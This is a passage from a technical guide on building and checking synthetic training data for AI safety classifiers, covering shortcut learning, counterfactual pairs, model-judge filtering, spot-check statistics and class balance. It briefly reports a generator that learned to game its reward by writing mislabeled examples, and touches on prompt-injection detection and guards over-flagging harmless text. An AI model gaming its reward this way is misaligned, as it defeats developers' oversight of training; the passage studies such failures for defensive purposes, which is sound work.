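Another reason to doubt that the added replies explain the whole difference is that they include no harmful replies with refusal language, so a refusal is still evidence for the harmless label. They do make the absence of a refusal weaker evidence of harm, because the harmless class now contains more replies that aren't refusals. A more direct remedy would be to add mixed replies labeled harmful, which would fill the nearly empty row of the table.

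The shortcut doesn't seem necessary for recognising refusals. Feng and colleagues switched off a small set of internal components in seven guards, which removed about four-fifths of the errors on mixed replies in their main tests. In the five guards that also report whether a reply is a refusal, the F1 score for that task changed by at most 2.11 points.

### Questions and commands

Another shortcut in WildGuardMix is the form of the prompt. Harmless prompts tend to be questions and harmful ones commands, as in SEA-Guard's data. In *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) used a word-label score like SEA-Guard's to find which words go with each label. The five strongest signs of a harmless prompt were the question mark and the words "I", "What", "How" and "can". One harmless prompt is "How do I crush the competition and come out on top?", while a harmful one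 is an instruction to write a blog post shaming a teenager.

To see whether guards rely on these words, the researchers built meaningless strings from the 100 words most typical of harmful prompts. WildGuard, a guard model trained on this data, and NemoGuard, trained on other data, generally flagged more of the strings as they got longer. They didn't react this way to strings of random words. Adding words typical of harmless prompts made the guards miss more harmful prompts. WildGuard missed up to 20 of 683 and NemoGuard up to 135.

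The researchers also compared WildGuard's precision on six test sets with the words in each set's harmless prompts. The middle columns show the average share of words in those prompts that are typical of each class.

| Dataset | Words typical of harmless prompts | Words typical of harmful prompts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard's training data | 33.0% | 16.5% | – |
| XSTest | 29.4% | 13.2% | 98.4% |
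| WildGuardTest | 17.5% | 27.6% | 92.6% |
| OR-Bench | 14.6% | 29.8% | 39.9% |
| ToxicChat | 10.7% | 23.8% | 57.4% |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 7.3% | 26.3% | 58.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 3.7% | 31.2% | 68.8% |

Precision is highest on XSTest, whose harmless prompts most resemble the training data. Tasawong and colleagues take this as evidence that the shortcut causes over-refusal elsewhere. The rest of the table supports that claim less well. JailbreakBench differs most from the training data, but WildGuard is more precise there than on three other sets. Precision also depends on how many harmful prompts each set contains, so the differences don't come from vocabulary alone.

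The harmful prompts in XSTest are a better test of how much WildGuard relies on the shortcut. On average, 36.2% of their words are typical of harmless prompts and only 13.5% are typical of harmful ones. A guard that only counted words would miss most of these prompts, but WildGuard catches 91.5%. Words influence its decisions, but it must be using other evidence too.

*The Illusion of Intent* finds a stronger dependence on words in linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations. The researchers measured AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after they removed lexical cues. Random guessing would give 0.5, so the probes then ranked most pairs in the wrong order.

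Correcting a shortcut after training has a cost. Tasawong and colleagues shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys most of its meaning but keeps its vocabulary. They took WildGuard's score for the shuffled text as an estimate of what the words alone contribute, then subtracted part of it from the original score:

corrected score = score(prompt) − α · λ · score(shuffled prompt)

Here α sets the strength of the correction, and λ depends on the share of words typical of the class that the correction targets. With α = 1, correcting for words typical of harmful prompts raised average precision from 69.2% to 75.0% but lowered recall from 93.6% to 86.3%. Correcting for words typical of harmless prompts raised recall to 95.0% but lowered precision to 65.1%. The model had relied on these words for correct decisions as well as wrong ones, and the correction gave it no better evidence to use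 instead.

Developers can prevent this shortcut more easily when they generate the data. They can add a slot for sentence form to the role template and request questions and commands equally often for both labels. In the running example, the extra slot doubles the grid from 2,400 cells to 4,800. When Tasawong and colleagues built SEA-Guard, they had the generator paraphrase prompts to reduce keyword bias. Paraphrasing helps with sentence form only if it turns some commands into questions and some questions into commands.

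### Harmful text in translation

An early version of *HaloGuard 1.0* learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. The developers had found that translated harmful prompts got past the guard much more often than English ones, so they translated harmful prompts into other languages but left the harmless prompts in English. The guard then flagged harmless sentences with near-total confidence, including the Chinese for "the weather is nice today".

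The guard's training data had no examples of harmless Chinese sentences, so adding more harmless English prompts wouldn't have fixed this. The developers now translate each harmful prompt together with a harmless counterpart. Translation models also tend to turn slang into formal prose, and a guard could learn to associate that formality with a label. To try to prevent this, the developers have the translation model identify the tone of the original first and then preserve it.

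On the same multilingual test, the smaller model wrongly flags 22.1% of English prompts, 22.5% of Chinese, Japanese and Korean prompts, and 22.9% of prompts in Arabic-script languages, so non-Latin script by itself no longer seems to count as evidence of harm. The developers call the fix only partial because false-positive rates in every language group other than English are well above 4.3%, but that figure is the model's average on different, English benchmarks. The developers give no error rates for the early version, so how much the fix contributed is hard to judge.

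The much higher rates for Indic and Southeast Asian languages must have another cause, and each group's rate may come from a single language. The paper presents these results as an evaluation on HaloGuard's own data, but its overall averages match what the group figures would give across the 17 languages of PolyGuardPrompts, a public test set whose only Indic language is Hindi and whose only Southeast Asian language is Thai.

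### Pairs that change the intent

The main remedy for shortcuts is to write examples in pairs that share a topic and vocabulary but differ in intent and label. The two phishing requests, one to write the email and one to explain it, are such a pair. Any feature both examples share occurs equally often in both classes, so it can't predict the label within the pairs, and the model has to use whatever differs.

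The method comes from *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, in which Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had people revise texts just enough to change their labels. One of their tasks used SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. A classifier has to decide whether the first sentence (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis got 69% of the original test set right, although the answer depends on both sentences. After retraining on a mixture of original and revised examples, it got 44%. This drop was the desired result, because most of the cues in the hypothesis no longer predicted the label.

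Classifiers that saw both sentences became better at handling revised examples:

| Training data | Accuracy on original examples | Accuracy on revised examples |
|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original examples | 77.8% | 55.4% |
| 8,300 original and revised examples | 73.5% | 67.1% |
| 500,000 original examples | 90.4% | 64.3% |

The small mixed set produced better results on revised examples than 60 times as much ordinary data. But it lowered accuracy on original examples by 4.3 points compared with an ordinary set of the same size. Some of that loss is to be expected if shortcuts raise scores on the original test set.

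For every harmful subcategory, HaloGuard's developers wrote a harmless mirror that keeps the topic and, where possible, the sensitive vocabulary, but changes the purpose to one of nine legitimate kinds, such as legal, historical, journalistic or forensic. They also included four to six real statutes, cases, agencies or incidents in each mirror and instructed the generator to leave out operational detail. A search-based check corrected about 3% of the citations.

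The pairing is complete for subcategories, but apparently not for individual records. The source data contains 155,769 harmless twins, so full one-to-one pairing would require 311,538 records with a pair identifier, but only 231,231 have one.

The paper doesn't report a comparison with a model trained on the same data without the pairs, so HaloGuard's high scores on English benchmarks don't show how much the pairs helped. *The Illusion of Intent* gives more direct evidence, but only from a pilot study. In that study, training on pairs made linear probes substantially more robust on harmful and harmless prompts with the same vocabulary.

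### Use and mention

Pairs can also teach a guard the use-mention distinction, which here is the difference between asserting a stereotype and quoting it to reject it. *When in Doubt, Cascade* (Nagireddy, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) found that IBM's social bias detector often confused the two. It flagged many chatbot replies that repeated a prejudiced claim to say it was inaccurate.

The researchers had the language model Mixtral write biased and unbiased statements together in pairs, covering about 50 kinds of prejudice. After removing duplicates from nearly a million pairs, they had just over 300,000 unique statements. They then tested detectors on 10,396 texts, half hate speech and half replies arguing against it.

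| Detector | Harmless texts flagged | Harmful texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human-curated data | 82.4% | 5.0% |
| Trained on human-curated data and about 1,000 generated statements | 70.6% | 4.0% |
| Trained on about 1,000 generated statements | 43.3% | 9.4% |
| Trained on all generated statements | 36.6% | 4.1% |
| Cascade of two detectors | 32.7% | 8.3% |

The cascade runs the original detector first and sends only the texts it flags to the detector trained on all the generated statements. A text counts as biased only if both flag it. This lowers false alarms slightly further but doubles the share of harmful texts missed.

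When the detector was trained only on generated statements, about 1,000 of them were enough for most of the improvement. Adding the same number to the human-curated data helped much less, probably because the older examples still rewarded the shortcut. A few pairs can't cancel a strong association in a large dataset. If a word occurs in 300 harmful records and 20 harmless ones, adding 100 pairs that contain the word gives 400 harmful and 120 harmless records, so 77% of the records with that word are still harmful, down from 94%.

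The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of pairing either. The detectors that improved most were trained on entirely different data, and the researchers didn't test any detector trained on unpaired generated statements.

### What pairs leave unsolved

Pairs are meant to change the intent while keeping the surface the same, but they can do this only approximately because a guard model receives only the text. Someone who wants to store household cleaners safely and someone who wants to hurt a neighbour may both ask which ones are dangerous to mix. If their messages are identical, no guard model can tell them apart. To give the two messages different labels, the writer has to put the intent into words, and those words are surface features too.

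For some subjects, changing the stated purpose doesn't make a request harmless. A request for instructions to make a nerve agent remains harmful even if the writer claims to be a historian. HaloGuard's harmless mirrors avoid this problem by excluding operational detail, but a model can then learn to treat detail as a sign of harm. That would be mostly right for chemical weapons, but it would often mislabel harmless requests about network security.

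The two texts in a pair can also differ too little. Joshi and He (2021) analyse this problem mathematically in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. They divide a text's features into robust ones, which bear on the label, and spurious ones. An ideal edit changes only robust features. If a label depends on several of them and the writer changes only a few, the rest are the same in both texts, so the pair doesn't teach the model to use them.

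The stated purpose of a request is easy to change in safety data. Suppose a writer makes each harmless request by adding only "for a fraud-awareness class" to a harmful one. A guard trained on these pairs learns to label requests by their stated purpose and to ignore what the person asks for.

Looser pairs can avoid some of these repetitive edits. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argue that minimal edits produce simplistic changes. They generated freer rewrites that stay similar to the original text but reverse its sentiment. In some settings, training on these rewrites worked better than training on hand-written pairs. But sentiment is easier to reverse than harmful intent, and a freer rewrite lets the generator introduce more of its own patterns.

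The three example pairs that Nagireddy and colleagues print show traces of this kind. One biased statement is that all Romani people are fortune tellers, and its unbiased counterpart is that some may practise fortune telling while others have different occupations. All three unbiased statements contain the word "may", and none of the biased ones do. The unbiased statement is also longer in every pair. A detector could separate these six statements just by checking for "may", though three pairs can't show how common the pattern is among 300,000 statements.

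The unbiased statements aren't clear cases of mention either, since they soften the stereotype instead of quoting and rejecting it. A detector that learned to rely on cautious wording would flag someone who repeats a stereotype bluntly and calls it a lie. This may be one reason the detector trained on all the pairs still flagged more than a third of the replies to hate speech.

HaloGuard's nine legitimate purposes could have a similar effect. If harmless prompts often mention statutes, agencies or historical cases, a model can learn to treat an academic tone as a sign of harmlessness. The developers apply attack-style framings to both harmful and harmless prompts, which partly counters this effect because the framings include educational pretexts and claims of authority.

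Before training the guard, a developer can check whether revision has left new traces in the data. Kaushik and colleagues tested whether revision leaves a recognisable style by training models to distinguish original texts from revised ones. A simple version for safety data is to train a bag-of-words classifier on some of the pairs and test it on the rest. If it predicts the labels much better than chance, its most heavily weighted words show how the two sides of the pairs differ. Some of those words will express real differences in intent, so the developer has to read examples before deciding what to change.

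The phishing pair would probably fail this test if the dataset contained thousands like it. The model would learn to associate "write" with harmful requests and "explain" with harmless ones, a bias similar to the one towards questions in WildGuardMix. The developer can prevent this by adding pairs in which the verbs have the opposite labels, such as a request to write a phishing warning for bank customers and a request to explain how to trick them into giving up their passwords.

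## Checking labels by model vote and by manual spot check

A generated record starts with the label the developer asked for, even if the text doesn't match it. Developers usually have model judges check every label first, because this is cheap, and then have people read a small sample. They often use the judges' votes to decide which records to keep, so this check also changes the training distribution.

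### Agreement filtering

In agreement filtering, a judge labels each record and the developer keeps only the records where the judge's label matches the intended one. Some developers use several judges and require a majority or unanimous vote. The filter is another factor in the survival chance a(x, y) in the formula for the finished dataset.

Let e be the share of wrong labels before filtering, f the share of wrong labels that the judge confirms, and s the share of correct labels that it confirms. The share of wrong labels afterwards is

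e · f / (e · f + (1 − e) · s)

Suppose 10% of labels are wrong, and the judge confirms 20% of the wrong labels and 90% of the correct ones. Keeping only the confirmed records lowers the error rate to 2.4%, but it also deletes 17% of all records, and slightly more than half of those had correct labels.

In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) tested a filter of this kind on customer-service conversations rather than safety data. They had an agent handle the same task twice, told it to aim for a different level of quality each time, and labelled the conversation with the higher target as better. Two small judge models then checked each label in turn. Separately, panels of three people compared 150 of the pairs, including those the judges rejected. The table shows how many labels the panels confirmed by majority vote.

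| Pairs | Total | Label confirmed by people | Label rejected by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 150 | 110 | 40 |
| Deleted by the first judge | 36 | 14 | 22 |
| Deleted by the second judge | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Kept | 104 | 88 | 16 |

Filtering with two judges raised the share of correct labels from 73.3% to 84.6%, almost entirely because of the first judge. The second removed two mislabeled pairs but also eight correctly labeled ones. Together the judges missed 16 of the 40 wrong labels.

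A very strict threshold doesn't guarantee clean data either. *DKL* (2026) used a Llama model to rate question-and-answer pairs about two books on a scale of 1 to 10, and kept only the pairs that scored 10. This removed 26% of the pairs for one book and 32% for the other, but only about 71% of the badly formed pairs that people had identified.

### Why ambiguous records disappear

A judge can disagree with a label because the label is wrong or because the case is hard, and the filter deletes the record either way. Suppose that 20% of a dataset consists of correctly labelled boundary examples, harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones. A judge labels clear records correctly 98% of the time and boundary examples only 50% of the time. If the judges' mistakes are independent, the filters have these effects:

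| Filter | Clear records kept | Boundary examples kept | Boundary share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| One judge | 98% | 50% | 11.3% |
| Majority of three | 99.9% | 50% | 11.1% |
| All three | 94.1% | 12.5% | 3.2% |

Requiring a unanimous vote removes most of the boundary examples, from which the model learns where the boundary lies. A majority vote keeps nearly all the clear records but no more of the boundary examples than a unanimous vote does.

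This happened in Rai's study of injected instructions in retrieved documents. The judge disagreed with the generator's label on 260 of the 5,233 records, and Rai set these aside. The disagreements clustered around an ambiguous class called "suspicious", for text that resembles an instruction and doesn't fit the user's question but isn't clearly an attack. The generator had written 200 such records, but only 6 remained among the 659 test records on which both models agreed, and Rai's detector recognised one of them.

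The filter also broke up about half of the 120 pairs of documents that share a sentence but have opposite labels. All the pairs were in the test portion, where the judge disputed 11% of records, compared with 4% in the training portion. Rai considers the pairs' labels reliable by construction and therefore tested the detector on all 120. The main results, including the 99.4% of attacks caught, come only from records where the judge agreed with the label, so they leave out many of the hardest cases.

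Agreement filters don't always favour easy records. Chang and colleagues' reviewers rated their confidence in each comparison from 0 to 2, and the average rose by only 0.02 after filtering. Those judges seem to have made their mistakes on easy and hard pairs alike.

A developer can also keep the ambiguous cases and label them as such. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DT-Guard*, collected 1,918,565 records from existing safety datasets and had the model GLM-5.1 label each one again. They kept a record if the new label matched the old one. If it didn't, they ran GLM-5.1 three more times. When all three runs agreed on a new label, experts either confirmed the correction or removed the record. When the runs disagreed, they labeled the record "Borderline". This class makes up about 5% of the training set after balancing.

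The process kept 1,121,574 records, or 58.46%. As described, it removes a record only after an expert has rejected a correction, so removing the rest would have taken almost 800,000 expert decisions. That seems implausible, so another step probably removed many of the records. The three extra votes all come from GLM-5.1, so they measure its consistency rather than its accuracy. If it makes the same mistake as the original dataset, the labels match and the record passes without anyone reading it.

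### Rules that treat the two classes differently

Some voting rules are stricter with one class than with another. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) have several models judge each record and take a majority vote. They delete a record labelled unsafe unless the judges confirm the label, but they delete a record labelled safe only if the judges contradict the label with enough confidence.

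| Existing label | Judges' majority | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Any | Keep |
| Unsafe | Safe | Any | Delete |
| Safe | Safe | Any | Keep |
| Safe | Unsafe | High | Delete |
| Safe | Unsafe | Low | Keep |

The rule therefore tends to remove subtle harmful requests and keep doubtful safe ones. One of the team's seed examples for self-harm is a request for songs to play when everything feels pointless and empty. A judge could easily call that request safe, and the rule would then delete it even if the judge was very unsure.

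Ilin and colleagues also clean data without a judge, by training a classifier and removing records that it still gets badly wrong. They change the training objective to try to make anomalies form a distinct group with high loss, separate from records that are merely difficult. After cleaning, F1, which measures decisions at one threshold, rose on all four test sets, including from 0.49 to 0.59 on ToxicChat. But the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a classifier ranks harmful texts above harmless ones, fell slightly on two of the four.

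### What judges respond to

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested whether model judges react to features unrelated to safety. They gave 11 models released in 2023 and 2024 pairs of replies that were identical except that one began with an apology. A sound judge would call every pair a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic version almost every time, with a net preference of 97 points out of 100. Command R preferred the version without the apology by 49 points, and Command R Plus was nearly neutral.

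The effect was smaller when the judges compared replies from two different models. Adding apologies to one model's replies in these comparisons shifted its win rate by up to 15 points, and changing the order of the two replies shifted it by up to 29. The judges agreed with the majority of human reviewers in 62% to 71% of cases. Judges that agreed more often weren't necessarily less sensitive to such features. Rerunning a judge with the same settings changed up to 5.7% of its votes.

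These tests compare replies, so they don't directly give the error rate of a filter that labels single records. Newer judges may do better. But a judge that treats an apology as a sign of safety would be especially damaging in reply data, because it would label a reply safe even if the apology were followed by harmful help. The agreement filter would then delete the examples a developer had written to counter the refusal shortcut.

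Combining judges helps if their biases differ. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant combined three models into a jury, chosen partly because some of their biases pointed in opposite directions. The jury was much less sensitive than most single judges, but it still reacted to apologies and to the order of the replies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest asking judges narrower questions, such as whether a reply contains misinformation, instead of which reply is safer.

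Judges can also label too many replies unsafe. *SARSteer* (2025), which concerns models that take audio input, compares a judge's labels with those of people who labelled 500 replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. The two sets of labels matched on 90.8% of replies. The judge labelled 43 of the 314 replies that people considered safe as unsafe (13.7%), mostly because of their topic. It labelled only 3 of the 186 that people considered unsafe as safe (1.6%). If this judge were used to remove examples whose labels it disagreed with, it would delete correctly labelled safe replies at more than eight times the rate of correctly labelled unsafe ones, and most of the lost safe replies would be on sensitive topics.

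Models that label text also make mistakes when the text is broken. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions. The model then often answered safety questions with a single letter, and Llama Guard labeled many of these answers unsafe, even though a single letter can't help anyone do harm.

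*HaloGuard 1.0* reports the clearest failure of a model check. It uses a model to verify that translated harmful prompts keep their original intent. In a pilot with 30 Amharic translations, the model rejected 29 that manual review found accurate. *HaloGuard 1.0* concludes that current models can't reliably judge such translations, and it turns the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. The one translation that passed was good, so reviewing only the accepted data would not have revealed the problem.

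Agreement between two model judges is weaker evidence that labels are correct than a model's agreement with people. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), which concerns the permissions that AI agents give to their helpers, describes a filter that kept 2,871 of 4,413 generated records. GPT-6 Sol agreed with the judge model on 91 of 100 records drawn before filtering. Sampling before filtering was sensible because it included records that the filter later rejected. But if both models overreact to the same topics, they will agree on the same mistakes.

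### How much a sample of 200 can show

A manual spot check is a person's review of a small part of the dataset. To estimate an error rate from it, the developer must choose the records at random and record a decision for every one. If a share p of the labels is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen records are all correct is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

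A developer who checks 200 records by hand will find at least one error 98% of the time if 2% of labels are wrong, but only 18% of the time if 0.1% are wrong.

If the developer finds no errors in a sample of n labels, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 3/n. This limit approximates the solution to (1 − p)^n = 0.05, where p is the error rate at which a sample would still contain no errors 5% of the time. A clean sample of 200 is therefore compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.5%, or about 128 wrong labels among 8,500 records.

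When the sample does contain errors, the Wilson interval gives a range for the true rate. If p̂ is the share of errors in the sample and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The developer in the running example found 4 errors in 200 records, so p̂ is 0.02. The limits are (0.0296 ± 0.0217) / 1.0192, or about 0.8% and 5.0%. The 8,500 records could therefore contain fewer than 70 wrong labels or more than 400. A simpler textbook formula, p̂ ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), gives 0.1% to 3.9%, which is too low when the sample contains few errors. If the sample contains no errors, this formula gives a range of zero width.

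The size of the dataset hardly affects how precisely a spot check estimates the error rate, as long as the sample is a small part of it. A sample of 200 records gives about as precise an estimate for 8.5 million records as for 8,500. A narrower range requires a larger sample. For example, 16 errors in 800 records would give a range of 1.2% to 3.2%.

The estimate for each class is less certain than the overall one. About 82 of the 200 records would be harmful. If all four errors were among them, the estimated error rate for that class would be 4.9%, with a range of 1.9% to 11.9%. Rai's result for the "suspicious" class, one correct answer out of six, is an extreme case. Its range is 3.0% to 56.4%, so we can conclude very little about how well the detector handles that class.

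A random spot check may miss small categories entirely. A category that makes up 1% of the data has 85 records, and a random sample of 200 will contain about two on average. It will contain none with probability 0.99^200, or 13%. If half the labels in that category were wrong, the sample would still miss all of those errors 37% of the time.

### Random, stratified and risk-based samples

Stratified sampling prevents such gaps by taking a set number of records from every category. The running example has 10 topics and 2 labels, so the developer could read 10 records from each of the 20 combinations. If half the labels in one combination were wrong, reading 10 records would almost certainly reveal it. A lower error rate could still go unnoticed, because 10 correct records are compatible with an error rate of up to 26%. Since the sample contains as many records from small categories as from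 large ones, the developer must weight each category's result by its share of the dataset to estimate the overall error rate.

Risk-based sampling concentrates on records likely to be mislabeled, such as those the judges disagree on or near-duplicates with opposite labels. It finds more errors per hour, but the error rate in the sample can't be taken as the error rate of the whole dataset. The developer can still estimate that rate by also sampling the other records and counting how many of each kind the dataset contains.

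Suppose judges dispute 300 of the 8,500 records. The developer reads 100 of these and finds 30 wrong labels, then reads 100 of the other 8,200 and finds 1. Each error in the disputed group represents 3 records, and the one in the undisputed group represents 82. The estimate for the whole dataset is therefore about 172 wrong labels, or 2.0%, although 15.5% of the records the developer read had wrong labels. The estimate is unstable because nearly half of it depends on the single undisputed record with a wrong label.

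| Method | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Estimating the overall error rate | Misses small categories |
| Stratified | Comparing categories | Leaves few records per category |
| Risk-based | Finding errors to investigate | Gives a misleading error rate without weights |

Shaheer and colleagues checked their injection dataset by skimming it, which can remove obvious junk but can't replace any of these methods. A person who scrolls through a file doesn't choose records at random or judge each one, so there is no sample size n to put into the formulas. Readers also tend to notice strange formatting and miss fluent text with the wrong label. If a reader notices only half of the errors, a true error rate of 4% looks like 2%, and a larger sample won't correct this.

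### What a spot check leaves out

The 200 records come only from the 8,500 that remained after filtering, so the check excludes the 3,500 that the rules and duplicate removal deleted. The sample could therefore contain no errors even if the filters removed most of the good examples of fraud.

A sample can't contain requests that the generator never wrote. Yu and colleagues' pipeline failed to cover 13 types of risk, and even someone who read all the finished data would notice the gaps only by comparing it with the list of risks.

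Some problems are visible only when records are compared. A reviewer who reads WildGuardMix's refusals of harmful prompts one at a time may well find every label correct and never notice that all the refusals are harmless. In the earlier example, a reviewer may also miss that only harmless messages open with a greeting.

A reviewer could notice the greetings by sorting the sample by label, since the two halves would look very different. Weaker patterns are hard to detect in so few records. If a phrase occurs in 4% of harmful records and 2% of harmless ones, a balanced sample of 200 will have it in about four harmful records and two harmless ones, and that difference could easily be chance. A script that counts words by label across the whole dataset would show the difference clearly.

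The overall error rate also doesn't show where the errors are. If 170 of the 8,500 labels are wrong, the rate is 2%. Those errors could be spread evenly, or they could all fall in one topic with 425 records, where 40% of the labels would be wrong. Concentrated errors would probably do much more harm to the trained model than evenly spread ones. If all four errors in the sample of 200 came from the same topic, the developer should read more records on that topic before trusting the average.

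### What reviewers see and how often they disagree

Reviewers tend to accept a proposed label if they see it before choosing their own. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people labeled themes in quotations from community discussions, some with suggestions from a language model and some without. People who saw the suggestions adopted many of them, which significantly changed the distribution of labels. The models also appeared more accurate when graded against these labels.

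Reviewers averaged 54 seconds per quotation without the suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them on the same dataset, though part of the increase may come from an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful. They also reported more confidence in their work with the suggestions, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor sign of independent judgment.

Many safety labels are less open to interpretation than themes in a discussion, so the effect may be smaller for blunt threats or plain cooking questions. It is still likely to matter for boundary examples. An easy remedy is to have annotators label the data before they see the model's labels. Annotators in *WhoSaidIt* (2026) did this, then could use the model's labels to find things they had missed, such as a remark showing that the speaker was vegetarian. In the disputed records that an expert rechecked, the annotators' original labels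 were usually right, but for many attributes they had found only about half of the cases. They would probably have found a larger share in a random sample.

People also disagree with each other. Researchers often report this with Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement P_o with the agreement P_e that chance would produce:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Suppose two reviewers agree on 90% of records and each calls 90% of them harmless. Chance alone would give 82% agreement, so κ is only 0.44. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two reviewers.

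*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) had three annotators independently label each of 1,725 prompt-reply pairs. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.72 for whether a reply is a refusal, 0.55 for whether a prompt is harmful and 0.50 for whether a reply is harmful. With agreement that low, an "error" found by a single reviewer may only be a difference of opinion. If reviewers can also mark a record as ambiguous, they don't have to count every doubtful label as right or wrong.

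### Three published audits

Rao and colleagues also audited the training half of WildGuardMix. GPT-4 had checked generated replies and their prompts, and records that didn't match their intended labels were moved to another category rather than deleted. The researchers then compared GPT-4's labels with human majority votes on 500 records. The table adds 95% Wilson intervals and Vishnubhotla and colleagues' smaller check of GPT-4o's labels.

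| Label | Records | Agreement with people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues: refusal | 500 | 95% | 92.7–96.6% |
| Rao and colleagues: harmful prompt | 500 | 92% | 89.3–94.1% |
| Rao and colleagues: harmful reply | 500 | 82% | 78.4–85.1% |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues: intent | 100 | 78% | 68.9–85.0% |

The audit supports Rao and colleagues' conclusion that the labels are of high quality for refusals and prompts. The support is weaker for harmful replies, where GPT-4 and the human majority differed on almost one record in five. People also agreed least with each other on this question. The audit left out 3,501 records from a set of deliberately complex examples, many of them replies that comply but add warnings. The team had created these examples because an early classifier kept mislabelling such replies, so they were probably among the hardest records to label.

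Vishnubhotla and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort prompts into innocuous, dual-use and harmful, checked 100 at random, and then drew 500 from the harmful group for a safety test. They describe these 500 as unambiguously harmful, but the 78% agreement in the check covers all three groups, so it doesn't show how many prompts in the harmful group belong there. That share could be much higher than 78% if most disagreements were between innocuous and dual-use, or lower if GPT-4o overused the harmful label. Reading 100 prompts from the harmful group would have given a direct estimate.

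Yu and colleagues had three models vote on whether each generated conversation snippet showed its intended risk. Three experts then judged a stratified sample of 1,720 snippets covering every generated risk type. The majority votes of the models and the experts agreed with a kappa of 0.82. This is one of the larger audits of synthetic safety data, but it includes only about 22 snippets per risk type. Even if all 22 were correct, up to about 13% of that type's labels could still be wrong.

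The experts also knew the intended label, because they were asked whether the snippet clearly showed the named risk. Schroeder and colleagues' results suggest that knowing the label makes a yes more likely. The models answered the same question, which could further raise their agreement with the experts. Asking the experts to name the risk themselves would have been a harder and more informative test.

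### From errors to causes

Deleting the errors found in a spot check barely improves the data. After the developer removes 4 wrong records, the 8,300 unread records still contain about 166 more if the estimated error rate of 2% is right. The errors are more useful as clues to what went wrong earlier.

Ilin and colleagues found one cause of wrong labels by reading generated examples. They had rewarded their generator for examples that were difficult for the classifier, but the trained classifier didn't improve as expected. The generator had learned to write unsafe text when asked for safe text, and the reverse. The classifier often labeled these examples correctly but was marked wrong, so the reward favored mislabeled examples. Deleting those examples would not have fixed the reward.

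Yu and colleagues had experts review sample dialogues before full-scale generation and revised the templates in response. HaloGuard's developers use a judge that rewrites drifting prompts instead of deleting them. If the harmless examples for one policy repeatedly drift into dangerous detail, the developers treat this as a fault in the policy text or the generation prompt. Rewriting keeps the number of records in each category the same but adds the judge's style to the data.

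In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025), three models voted on the correct labels for existing datasets, and a person read 500 of the records where the vote contradicted the original label. If more than half of the original labels in that sample were correct, the researchers restored the disputed records to keep the data close to its original distribution. Restoring disputed records is sometimes right because it avoids losing every hard case, but this threshold is low. A set that barely passes could bring back almost as many wrong or ambiguous labels as correct ones.

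### A protocol that includes rejected records

The developer in the running example could carry out a sound check by reading 400 records, half of them from the finished data and half from the deleted data:

1. Before reading anything, write down what counts as a wrong label and fix the sample sizes. Include "ambiguous" as a possible answer.
2. Draw 200 records at random from the 8,500 that survived, and report the error rate with its Wilson interval. Add records from any topic and label with fewer than 10 in the sample, but leave these out of the overall rate.
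3. Draw 50 deleted records from each of four groups: harmful and harmless records that the rules removed, and harmful and harmless records that duplicate removal deleted. If a judge also filters the data, sample its rejections in each class and language.
4. Mix the 400 records and hide the proposed label, the judge's vote and whether the record survived. Have two people label each one independently, and a third settle disagreements.
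5. Reveal the hidden information and decide whether each deletion was justified. For a near-duplicate, this means reading it beside the record that replaced it, to see whether the two differ in intent.
6. Trace the errors to a template, filter or judge, correct that step and run it again. Then draw a new sample, because the old estimate describes data that no longer exists.

Schroeder and colleagues' participants needed 54 seconds per text without suggestions. At that rate, two people would spend about 12 hours between them on the first reading.

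The deleted records may be more informative than the kept ones. Suppose 20 of the 50 sampled harmful records that the rules deleted were usable. The estimated usable share of all 1,200 such deletions would then be 40%, with a range of 28% to 54%, or roughly 330 to 650 records. The developer could find out which topics the usable records came from and restore them before balancing the classes.

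## Class balance: the ratio of harmful to harmless examples and the make-up of each class

The last step before training is balancing, which can mean evening out harmful and harmless examples, the categories of harm (such as fraud and self-harm), or the kinds of example within a class (such as blunt and disguised requests). A dataset can be even in one of these respects and very uneven in another. The training set that Liu and colleagues built for DT-Guard is 39% unsafe, but attacks that use jailbreaks or similar techniques make up only 1.35% of it.

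The 3,500 harmful and 3,500 harmless records in the running example could hide the same problem. Suppose the generator wrote 600 harmful records on each of ten topics, and the filters kept only 90 of those about fraud. Fraud's share of the harmful class would fall from 10% to 2.6%, and discarding harmless records wouldn't change that.

### Why developers balance the two classes

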